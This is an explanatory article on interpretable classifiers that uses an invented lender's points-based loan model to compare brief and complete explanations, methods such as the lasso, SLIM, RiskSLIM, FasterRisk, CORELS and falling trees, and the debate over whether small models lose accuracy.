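# Short, Actionable Explanations versus Fuller Ones in Interpretable Classifiers

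## What is given up when an explanation is kept short?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and a hospital might use one to sort patients into high and low risk. The classifier works from features, which are single pieces of information about a case, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the known outcomes of past cases as well as it can. This procedure doesn't ensure that a person can easily follow the rule, which may combine thousands of numbers in ways that nobody can read.

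Some researchers build interpretable classifiers, which a person can read and follow, such as a few rules, a small decision tree or a sum of points. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make its reasoning easier for humans to understand. Other researchers leave the complicated model alone and, after training, use a separate method to generate a post-hoc explanation of its output. Many of these methods simulate removing a feature and record how the model's behaviour changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fitted 26 of them into one framework. A post-hoc explanation can be local, covering one prediction such as a single patient's diagnosis, or global, covering the model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

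Designers have to decide how much to show. They usually assume that people can use, check and respond to a short explanation more easily than a long one. What is lost by keeping it short depends on whether they shortened the model itself or only the explanation of it.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender decides on loans with a scoring system, a classifier that adds small whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. An applicant gets 3 points for a missed payment in the past year, 2 for using over half of the available credit, and 1 for having spent under a year in the current job. The lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. Applicant A has missed a payment and uses over half of the available credit, so A scores 5 and is refused. Applicant B meets all three conditions, scores 6 and is also refused.

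Three yes-or-no conditions allow only eight kinds of applicant, so a small table holds everything this model will ever do.

| Missed payment | Over half of credit | Under a year in job | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 2 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | refuse |
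| yes | yes | no | 5 | refuse (Applicant A) |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | refuse (Applicant B) |

The same lender could use a second model of the same loans with 20 features, such as income, age of the oldest account and number of recent applications, each with its own weight. Even if all 20 were yes-or-no conditions, a full table of their combinations would need 1,048,576 rows.

### The vocabulary

Global sparsity is how few parts the whole model has, such as the terms of a linear model or the leaves of a decision tree. The scoring system has three weighted features and is globally sparse; the 20-feature model is much less so. Decision sparsity is how few features are needed to account for a single decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures it with the Sparse Explanation Value and gives the example of an applicant whom a lender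 turns down for having no credit history. One feature accounts for that refusal, however many the model contains. In the invented example, removing B's missed payment lowers the total from 6 to 3, so one feature is enough there too. A decision by a three-feature model never takes more than three features to account for, but a decision by a 20-feature model may also take only one.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a sound explanation as "nothing but the truth" and a complete one as "the whole truth". If the lender writes to B, "Your missed payment counted against you", the explanation is sound but very incomplete. "We refuse everyone who has missed a payment" is unsound, because the fifth row of the table shows an applicant who missed a payment and was approved. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. *Explaining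 Explanations* (2018) defines completeness as describing a system's operation accurately, which combines the two ideas.

Fidelity is how closely a simplified model or explanation reproduces the outputs of the fuller one. The unsound rule about missed payments agrees with the scoring system on seven rows out of eight, but how often it agrees in practice depends on who applies. If half of all applicants had a missed payment and neither of the other conditions, the rule would give the wrong answer for that half. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses "fidelity" more broadly, as a heading for both soundness and completeness.

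Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. Anyone who can add 3, 2 and 1 can simulate the scoring system, but they would need paper or a calculator to simulate a model with twenty decimal weights.

### Two trade-offs that look like one

Suppose the lender gives up the 20-feature model for the scoring system. If some of the abandoned features carried real information about who repays, the lender will now misjudge more applicants. This is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, and measuring it takes data on what borrowers went on to do. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always falls as sparsity rises, particularly for extremely small models. They deny, though, that any evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since sparsity is only one of the things that can make a model understandable. (A classifier of photographs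 that used only a few pixels would be sparse, and nobody would find it interpretable.)

The trade-off between simplicity and completeness concerns how fully an explanation describes the model, so one can measure it without knowing whether any borrower repaid. Shortening the explanation doesn't change how well the model predicts. Suppose the lender writes to both applicants: "We refused you because you missed a payment and use over half of your available credit." This is true of both. Both pay down their debt and reapply. Applicant A scores 3 and gets the loan, but Applicant B scores 4 and is refused again because of a new job, which the letter left out.

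*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a tension between faithfulness and simplicity that arises when the explanation is less than the entire model, presumably because the model is too complex to understand. The lender's three lines of points are the entire model, so they can be both brief and complete. Shrinking a model to this size may make it less accurate, but the explanation doesn't have to leave anything out. If the designer instead keeps a large model and shortens only the explanation, the model stays as accurate as it was, but the explanation omits some of how it decides.

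A shorter explanation sometimes loses almost nothing. In the table, the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have missed a payment and meet at least one of the other two conditions. This rule gives the same decisions as the scoring system in all eight rows, but it omits the totals, so a reader can no longer see that B is further from approval than A.

An explanation that is sufficiently simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function f. Let f be the model and g an explanation that also gives an output for every input. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a fixed constant, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not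 exceed K(g) by more than c. Rudin and colleagues make the same point informally, remarking that a perfect simple approximation would make the black box (the unreadable model) unnecessary.

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might affect one applicant in ten or one in a hundred million. It also applies only to explanations that stand in for the model on every input, not to explanations of a single decision. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes this narrower scope as the premise of local methods such as LIME, which explain one prediction at a time so that the explanation can be both simple and faithful to the model near that input. However, A's explanation may not hold for anybody else.

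There are two trade-offs here, because a "richer" explanation can mean either a richer model, with 20 features instead of three, or a fuller account of the same model, such as the whole table instead of one reason. The model can get richer while the account of it gets poorer, as when a lender replaces the scoring system with the 20-feature model but gives applicants only the top two reasons. The fullest account is also not always worth having. *Explaining Explanations* points out that one can always explain a neural network with perfect completeness by listing all of its parameters and mathematical operations, which would help almost nobody. That paper recommends judging an explanation method along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete, rather than at a single point. How well people do at different points on the curve has to be tested. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*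 (2017) summarises one experiment, by Kulesza and colleagues, in which completeness mattered more than soundness.

### What "interpretable" means

Much of the confusion comes from the word "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and distinguished two families of meaning. The first is transparency, which concerns how the model works. In its strictest sense, simulatability, a person can take in the whole model at once and step through the calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability is looser and requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. The second family is post-hoc interpretation,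 which can convey something useful about a prediction without revealing the mechanism. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc way.

A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. For example, a linear model with ten thousand sensible features is decomposable, but nobody can simulate it. A decision tree may have hundreds of leaves even though any one case passes through only a few questions. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or tree is interpretable merely because of its form.

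Decomposability can mislead, especially in small models, because a feature's weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model's weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Likewise, the lender's model gives a missed payment 3 points alongside two other features, and that weight could change if the model were trained with 17 more. An applicant who takes the 3 points as a measure of how dangerous missed payments are is reading too much into them.

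In the 2016 version, Lipton suggested that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, but that few would say anyone could contemplate a thousand. The lender's larger model would meet that standard if it was a plain weighted sum. Lipton cited no experiment for the figure. The magazine version omits it and widens the range of disagreement over what counts as "reasonable" time from a couple of orders of magnitude to several.

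### Three people who have to act

Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable also needs to specify to whom. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system, from its creators to the people whose data trained it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses four: developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. An explanation is actionable to the extent that it lets a specified person take a concrete and effective step. Three kinds of actor are enough for assessing this, because developers and auditors both need to find what is wrong with the model and can be grouped together.

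The loan officer usually decides in a hurry, with the model's help. Dhar and colleagues ask that explanations for such people be efficient and fit the context. The scoring system does well by this standard. If A's missed payment turns out to be a clerical error, the officer can see at once that the total falls from 5 to 2 and that the refusal no longer stands.

The applicant needs to know why this application failed and what would change the result, or else which mistaken premise to contest. Most of the model is irrelevant to that. One or two features may be enough, provided they are the right ones and nothing decisive is missing, a condition the letter to B did not meet.

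A reason for one refusal is almost useless to an auditor or developer. Someone checking whether the point for a new job falls mainly on younger applicants needs to see both the data behind the model and how it treats everyone. Dhar and colleagues accordingly match developers and validators with global methods, and operators and subjects with local ones. Auditors benefit more from a complete explanation than anyone else does, and they have more time to study it.

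These needs can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it. Lipton gives a real example: borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. In the invented system, this would take 2 points off A's score and secure the loan, though A would be no better able to repay it. One person may also fill two roles, as when a developer audits the model. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, cautiously concludes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

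### The argument from working memory

Researchers often appeal to psychology to justify small models. Rudin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both state that humans can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, citing Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) put the limit lower, at three to five items, about four on average, and described Miller's seven as "a rough estimate and a rhetorical device". Miller himself suspected, at the end of his paper, that all its sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

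The scoring system fits comfortably within either figure, and the 20-feature model exceeds both. However, the psychology does not support limiting a classifier to seven features, or to four.

The limit applies to chunks, meaning familiar units, and one chunk can hold a lot of information. *The Magical Number Seven* reports that people could repeat back about nine binary digits or about five random one-syllable words, although each word carries far more information than a digit. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practised renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. An experienced loan officer may likewise take in "thin credit file" as one unit where a newcomer sees four features. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) therefore asks what form the chunks of an explanation take and how they are organised, as well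 as how many there are. Rudin and colleagues describe loan models that use chunking, with small sub-models for length of credit, history of default and so on feeding into a larger one.

However, a designer cannot create chunks just by naming them. Smith's volunteers, who studied the renaming schemes for five or ten minutes, improved less than he expected. Lage and colleagues found something similar with explanations made of rules: people took longer when a new concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out, unnamed, in a longer line. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the page harder to scan. People may also need more than a minute with a new term before they can treat it as a chunk.

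Memory span also measures what people can hold in mind without looking, but most people who use an explanation can look at it. Lage and colleagues gave participants rule sets of two, five and ten lines and left them on the screen. Participants tended to answer more slowly when there were more lines, with no clear effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, however, so any difficulty probably showed up as slower answers. The memory limit does matter where practitioners must carry the model in their heads, as Rudin and colleagues say some do in healthcare and criminal justice, but it varies with the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not rehearse silently, and the equivalent of six chunks or eight words under other conditions.

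Finally, the amount people can hold in mind doesn't determine how much they need to know. A lender that approved everybody would have a model with no features, which anyone could remember but which would be useless for deciding on loans. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, use a similar case to distinguish models that people can apply from models that people find convincing. In their crowdsourced study, 390 participants made nearly 3,000 judgments about rules in four domains. Participants showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they weakly preferred longer ones. This is evidence against assuming that people always want brevity, but it doesn't show that longer rules are better, because finding a rule convincing is different from using it correctly. Lage and colleagues, who themselves cite Miller,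 argue that "how sparse?" and "how long?" should be answered by experiments with the specific explanations being considered.

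## How is a classifier made small enough to use by hand?

Scoring systems are much older than the algorithms that now produce them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces them back at least to Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate how likely they were to succeed on parole. Doctors still use CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts agreed on its points: one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. Other scores began as fitted equations. The developers of SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, multiplied each coefficient by 10 and rounded it to the nearest whole number (Ustun and Rudin, 2015, *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*).

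With either procedure, the designer can't know whether another equally short set of points would have predicted better. Newer methods therefore account for the model's size during training. Training a classifier means choosing its coefficients, the weights on its features, to minimise a loss, which measures how poorly its predictions fit past cases. To keep the model small, the designer can add a penalty for size to the loss or rule out models above a given size.

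### Shrinking coefficients or counting them

The best-known penalty is the lasso. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, give it as their standard example of a sparse method, because it drives many coefficients to exactly zero and so drops their features. It minimises

L(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|),

where L is the loss, w₁ to wₚ are the coefficients of the p features, and λ is a number that the designer sets. A larger λ makes large coefficients more expensive.

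As a simplified case, suppose each coefficient affects the loss independently of the others, and moving it from its best value b to w adds ½(w − b)² to the loss. Lowering a positive coefficient by a tiny amount δ reduces the lasso penalty by λδ and increases the loss by about (b − w)δ. Lowering it further reduces the total until b − w equals λ or the coefficient reaches zero. The lasso therefore moves every coefficient towards zero by λ, and any that were smaller than λ become zero. If the best values are 1.45, 0.98, 0.52 and 0.20, and λ is 0.30, the lasso returns 1.15, 0.68, 0.22 and 0. It has dropped the weakest feature, as the designer wanted, but it has also shrunk the other three coefficients.

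The alternative is to limit the number of features directly:

minimise L(w) subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖w‖₀ is the number of coefficients that are not zero. With k = 3, the same four values become 1.45, 0.98, 0.52 and 0. A coefficient of 10 uses up one place in the limit and so does a coefficient of 0.1, so nothing pushes the surviving coefficients towards zero. A designer can get the same effect by adding a fixed penalty for each feature used.

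The difference matters most for very small models. To keep only two features in this example, the lasso needs a λ of at least 0.52, which shrinks their coefficients from the best values of 1.45 and 0.98 to 0.93 and 0.46. Liu and colleagues cite this bias as one reason the lasso is a poor starting point for scoring systems. Refitting the chosen features without a penalty removes the shrinkage, but it doesn't help if the lasso chose the wrong features. The lasso is sure to find the right ones only under restrictive conditions, which Ustun and Rudin say are rarely met in practice.

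The lasso is still popular because it is fast. Its penalty has no sudden jumps, so an algorithm can improve a solution step by step until it reaches the best one. Limiting the number of features instead requires comparing separate sets of features. A computer can easily check the 1,140 ways to choose three features from 20, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

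### Turning coefficients into points

A short equation can still be awkward to use by hand. Suppose the lender's three points come from a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum s into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The fitted coefficients are 1.45 for a missed payment, 0.98 for using over half of the available credit and 0.52 for under a year in the job, with a constant of −1.75. The lender refuses anyone whose sum is above zero, which means a predicted risk of default above 50%.

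If the lender divides all four numbers by 0.5, the coefficients become 2.90, 1.96 and 1.04, which round to 3, 2 and 1. The constant becomes −3.5, and since points are whole numbers, the lender refuses applicants with 4 or more. If the lender rounds the original coefficients without dividing, all three become 1, and with the constant of −1.75 the lender refuses applicants with 2 or more.

| Missed payment | Over half of credit | Under a year in job | Fitted sum | Divided by 0.5, then rounded | Rounded directly |
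|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −1.75, approve | 0, approve | 0, approve |
| no | no | yes | −1.23, approve | 1, approve | 1, approve |
| no | yes | no | −0.77, approve | 2, approve | 1, approve |
| no | yes | yes | −0.25, approve | 3, approve | **2, refuse** |
| yes | no | no | −0.30, approve | 3, approve | 1, approve |
| yes | no | yes | 0.22, refuse | 4, refuse | 2, refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 0.68, refuse | 5, refuse | 2, refuse |
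| yes | yes | yes | 1.20, refuse | 6, refuse | 3, refuse |

Dividing before rounding changes none of the eight decisions. Rounding directly changes one, refusing the applicant who uses a lot of credit and has a new job but has never missed a payment. No other threshold would fix this, because that applicant now has the same 2 points as someone with a missed payment and a new job, whom the fitted equation refuses.

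Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, turned this kind of rescaling into a recipe that they call select-regress-and-round. The designer first picks k features by forward stepwise regression, which adds one feature at a time. A lasso logistic regression on those k features then gives coefficients β₁ to βₖ. Finally, with M as the largest number of points allowed, each coefficient becomes

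wⱼ = Round(M βⱼ / maxᵢ|βᵢ|).

For the lender, M = 3 gives 3, 2.03 and 1.08, which again round to 3, 2 and 1. The last two steps can also remove features, because the lasso may set a coefficient to zero and a small coefficient may round to zero.

Jung and colleagues give an example about bail in a large American city. From 64 available features, they chose age and past failures to appear, because both were already known to predict strongly whether a defendant would miss a court date. They turned these into a checklist that a judge could add up without paper. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points for age, and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2. One earlier failure to appear adds 6 points, and four or more add 10. With a threshold of 10.5, a 22-year-old who has missed court once scores 12 and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record scores 8 and goes free until trial.

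Rounding does not always work as well as it does for the lender. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lasso model whose coefficients begin 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which discards three of the six features and gives the other three equal weight. Jung and colleagues' formula with M = 3 would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. This is better, but the formula tries only one of infinitely many possible multipliers. It also rounds each coefficient separately, although an error in one could offset an error in another.

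### Searching for the points directly

Ustun and Rudin avoid rounding altogether. Their method, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model or SLIM, considers only whole-number coefficients from a set such as −10 to 10, and minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + C₀‖w‖₀ + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|).

The middle term adds a fixed penalty, C₀, for each feature. C₀ is the most accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove a feature. If C₀ is 0.01 and the lender has 1,000 past loans, a feature stays in the model only if it prevents at least ten mistakes. The last term resembles the lasso penalty, but ε is too small to affect accuracy or the number of features. It only breaks ties in favour of smaller coefficients, so the search returns 3, 2 and 1 rather than 6, 4 and 2, which would make the same decisions with the refusal threshold at 8.

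This tie-break could also change the proportions of the lender's points. Points of 2, 1 and 1, with refusal at 3, also reproduce all eight decisions in the table, so if those decisions are the most accurate available, SLIM would select 2:1:1 over 3:2:1. The new points are easier to remember, but they distinguish less finely between levels of risk. An applicant with a missed payment and a new job now scores the same as Applicant A, who has a missed payment and high credit use, although the fitted equation puts their risks of default at 55% and 66%. This difference doesn't affect which points SLIM selects, because its loss counts only wrong decisions.

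SLIM fits a classifier using integer programming, a family of methods for optimising over whole numbers. Each training case has a yes-or-no variable for whether the model gets it wrong, and each feature has one for whether the model uses it. A solver searches the combinations. Because errors and feature use are explicit variables, the designer can add hard requirements, such as at most ten features or a maximum false positive rate (the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags). Ustun and Rudin used SLIM in this way to build a screening score for sleep apnoea with Massachusetts General Hospital.

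Many users need a probability and not just a decision. A lender might approve borrowers with a 44% risk and a 15% risk but charge them very different interest rates. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) adapts SLIM to produce probabilities. The new method, RiskSLIM, keeps the small whole numbers and the penalty per feature but replaces the count of errors with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 for a borrower who defaulted and −1 for one who repaid. Suppose the model gave two borrowers risks of 77% and 55%, and both repaid. SLIM counts one error for each, but the logistic loss is 1.46 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so training favours models whose probabilities are close to the truth. The aim is a calibrated model, in which about 44% of the people given a 44% risk default.

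The logistic loss is a curve, which makes the search harder. RiskSLIM approximates it with cutting planes, which are flat surfaces that touch the loss at one point and lie below it everywhere else. The solver works with these planes because they take much less computation to evaluate than the loss on every training case. Each new plane raises the lower bound on the score that any remaining model could reach. When that bound equals the score of the best model found so far, no better model exists. Earlier algorithms of this kind solved a complete whole-number problem before adding each plane, and the time needed to solve these problems grew exponentially. Ustun and Rudin add the planes during a single search.

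RiskSLIM's proof of optimality helps the designer work out why a score performs badly. If a rounded score performs badly, the designer can't tell whether the rounding was careless or the limits on size were too strict. If RiskSLIM proves that a score is the best possible within those limits and it still performs badly, the limits are the cause, and the designer knows to allow another feature or larger numbers. The proof covers only the training data, however, so the designer has to test the score on cases the search did not use to check whether it also works for next year's applicants.

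RiskSLIM can be slow, since the number of branches it must keep track of may grow exponentially with the number of features. FasterRisk gives up the proof in exchange for speed. It allows at most k features and whole-number points from −5 to 5, and it also searches over a multiplier m, so that the risk for a given total is 1/(1 + e^(−total/m)), where the total includes the constant. (Dividing the lender's coefficients by 0.5 amounts to choosing m = 2.) The method has three steps:

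1. A beam search builds up the model one feature at a time. At each size it keeps the ten best models and tries adding every remaining feature to each of them. This works well if one of the best five-feature models contains one of the best four-feature models, which is usually a reasonable bet but can fail.
2. The algorithm collects other models of the same size that use different features and have nearly as low a loss.
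3. For each model in the collection, it tries a range of multipliers, 20 by default. After each multiplication it rounds the coefficients one by one, taking account of how they jointly affect the loss.

The whole procedure takes minutes, and Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the rounding can add to the loss. It also returns many scores where SLIM and RiskSLIM return one. On a set of breast biopsies, two of its five-item scores ranked the test cases almost equally well. One gave points for an oval shape, and the other replaced this with a point for being 45 or older. A doctor could pick whichever made more medical sense. (The full collection of near-best models is called the Rashomon set, and the next section explains why it is often large.)

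For yes-or-no decisions, searching for an optimal model may gain very little over simple rounding. Jung and colleagues compared select-regress-and-round with SLIM on 22 public datasets, allowing both methods five features and points from −3 to 3. Both averaged 86% accuracy on held-out cases. SLIM had up to six hours per model but proved its answer optimal on only seven datasets, and the two methods were nearly identical on those seven as well. They report similar results for how well the scores ranked cases. This is good evidence that a designer who needs an accurate checklist can start with select-regress-and-round. It is weaker evidence about calibrated probabilities, where Ustun and Rudin find that rounding does damage that is difficult to fix, and it does not help a designer who has to guarantee a particular false positive rate.

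### Rule lists and trees

Points suit features that add up, but some decisions are easier to express as a sequence of questions. The lender's policy could be written as a rule list: if the applicant has no missed payment, approve; otherwise, if they use over half of their credit, refuse; otherwise, if they have been in the job for under a year, refuse; otherwise, approve. This list makes the same eight decisions as the points.

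CORELS, the algorithm described in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), finds the best list of this kind from a supply of candidate conditions. Its objective, which *Fairwashing* (2019) restates, is the misclassification error plus a penalty for length:

error + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point. Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible lists. The order of the rules matters, so 100 conditions yield about nine billion different sequences of five, even before the algorithm decides what each rule predicts.

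CORELS searches a tree of partial lists, adding one rule to the end of a list at each step. Later rules can't change what earlier ones have decided, so a partial list's error plus its length penalty sets a minimum score for every list that begins the same way. As *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains, the algorithm discards a partial list as soon as this minimum exceeds the best complete score so far. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the best list so far has three rules and 12% error, for a score of 0.15. A partial list that begins "if the applicant has a new job, refuse" might already get 14.5% of all applicants wrong. Its minimum score is 0.145 + 0.01 = 0.155, so CORELS can drop it along with the millions of lists that start with it.

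Other bounds prune the search further. A rule that applies to fewer than 1% of applicants can't reduce the error by as much as one percentage point, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty for adding it always exceeds the reduction in error. When two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same applicants, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it generally found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove it was the best. With many more features, the user may have to stop the search early and accept a list without that proof.

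Decision trees raise the same problem. The classical algorithms are greedy. They choose the question that looks best now, split the cases, and repeat, without checking whether a worse first question would have led to a better tree. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with newer methods that can prove a tree optimal, such as GOSDT (Lin and colleagues, 2020). For ordinary classification, GOSDT minimizes the error plus λ for each leaf, an endpoint where the tree gives its answer. Each additional question adds one leaf, so λ is again the penalty per question.

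Each question in a tree divides the cases into two groups, so the algorithm can look for the best subtree in each group separately. Asking about missed payments and then about credit use leads to the same group of applicants as asking in the opposite order, so the algorithm finds the best subtree for that group once and reuses it. As with rule lists, it abandons any branch whose minimum possible score is already too high.

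### Settling the highest risks first

A penalty on leaves limits the size of the whole tree, but it doesn't control who gets a quick answer. In the lender's rule list, people without a missed payment need only one question, while an applicant who is refused for a missed payment and a new job needs three. This order suits a lender that mainly wants to approve safe applicants quickly, but it would be bad for a nurse who has to find the sickest patients in a waiting room.

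In a falling rule list, the estimated risk must go down from each rule to the next, so the first rule covers the people at highest risk. The lender's list could rate applicants with a missed payment and high credit use as high risk, then any remaining applicants with a missed payment and a new job as lower, then any remaining with high credit use and a new job as lower still, and everyone else as lowest. Babbar and colleagues point out that earlier algorithms for building such lists relied on random sampling and could not guarantee finding the best one. These algorithms also needed ready-made rules, and a list has only one path, which limits what it can express.

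Falling trees allow branches. Their constraint applies wherever a question leads to a leaf on one side and to further questions on the other: the risk in that leaf must be at least as high as the risk in every leaf on the other side. Babbar and colleagues' algorithm, GRAVITree, minimises

error + μH(T),

where H(T) is the number of questions in tree T that lead to further questions on both sides, and μ is the price of each such branch. It also limits the depth of the tree and requires each leaf to cover a minimum share of the cases. With a high μ the result is a rule list, and with a low μ it can be a bushy tree.

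The lender's original list violates the constraint. Its first question sends everyone without a missed payment to a leaf where the fitted risks run from 15% to 44%, while people at 66% and above remain unclassified. The lender can fix this by also asking people without a missed payment about their credit use. The first question then no longer leads directly to a leaf, so the constraint doesn't apply to it. The extra question changes no decisions, but it creates a branch and adds μ to the objective.

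Whether the branch justifies its penalty depends on who applies. A one-question rule that refuses everyone with a missed payment also satisfies the constraint, and it has no branches. The tree differs from this rule only in approving people whose sole problem is the missed payment. Their fitted risk is 43%, so refusing them is a mistake 57% of the time and approving them 43% of the time. With μ = 0.01, the tree has the better objective if these people make up more than about 7% of applicants.

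The constraint also speeds up the search. If 60% of the cases in a group are positive, at least one leaf must have 60% or more, however the algorithm divides the group. GRAVITree can therefore immediately discard any question that creates a group with a higher share of positive cases than the leaf just above it.

Babbar and colleagues compared trees (μ = 0.01) with falling rule lists (μ = 1) on 21 datasets. The lists classified positive cases in fewer questions on 20 of them, which is unsurprising for such a restricted kind of model. The trees had lower overall error on 18. Babbar and colleagues also write that the trees generally missed fewer positive cases, but their results don't support this, since each kind of model missed fewer on ten datasets and they tied on one.

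Results on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset (BCW) show why the number of questions can't be the only measure. The table combines results from three comparisons in the paper. FRAME, which Babbar and colleagues built as a baseline, is an approximate method for falling rule lists.

| Model on BCW | Questions per positive case | Positive cases missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tree (GRAVITree, μ = 0.01) | 2.96 | 7.5% | 7.0% |
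| Falling list, one condition per rule (GRAVITree, μ = 1) | 2.92 to 2.95 | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Falling list, one condition per rule (FRAME) | 2.88 | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Falling list, up to two conditions per rule (FRAME) | 4.48 | 6.8% | 8.2% |

Both algorithms miss over a fifth of the positive cases when each rule has only one condition. Allowing two conditions cuts this to 6.8% but adds about one and a half questions. The overall error barely changes, so a designer who looked only at accuracy and brevity would choose a one-condition list and miss three times as many positive cases. The tree does well on all three measures here because branching lets it combine conditions where they are useful. Its advantage in brevity is less certain than it looks in the table, since another table in the paper gives 4.07 questions per positive case for what seems to be the same setting. That may be a labelling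 error, because the paper elsewhere gives 4.07 as an average without restricting it to positive cases.

Putting high risks first also tends to increase error. GRAVITree needed fewer questions for positive cases than TreeFARMS on 16 of 22 datasets, but its overall error was generally higher. TreeFARMS finds near-best trees under a penalty on leaves and has no falling constraint. On a mushroom dataset, GRAVITree saved about one question per positive case, but error rose from 0.7% to 3.0% and the share of positive cases missed rose from 1.4% to 3.4%.

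Babbar and colleagues also built falling trees to predict deaths in intensive care. A list with no branches classified 66% of test cases correctly, and a tree with two branches classified 71% correctly. Before training, they discarded most of the survivors to raise the share of deaths in the data from about 10% to half. This stopped the search from returning models that predicted survival for everyone, but it inflated the risks shown in the leaves. A leaf marked 80% would correspond to a risk of about 32% among the original patients. The leaves are still ranked correctly by risk, so a doctor could use the tree to decide whom to see first, but would need to recalibrate it before telling a family the patient's chances.

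## How much accuracy does a small classifier lose?

Even the best scoring system of a given size might predict much worse than a larger model. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a designer must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model.

Rudin argues that complex classifiers, such as deep neural networks or combinations of many decision trees (random forests and boosted trees), often predict no better than logistic regression or a short rule list when the data is well prepared. This claim applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images but, at the time of writing, had not encountered a high-stakes application that required a complete black box.

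Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. It draws on more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates. This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the result doesn't show that every complex model would do as badly. Rudin relies on other studies for the broader claim. In those studies, standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

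Rudin also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark that runs every algorithm on the same fixed dataset would not measure this improvement. The most accurate models the team found were sparse.

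However, once a team has used a readable model to clean its data, it can train boosted trees on the cleaned data. The readable model may have been useful to the project without being the best one to deploy. Meeting Rudin's conditions also takes a lot of work, since the designer has to construct the meaningful features.

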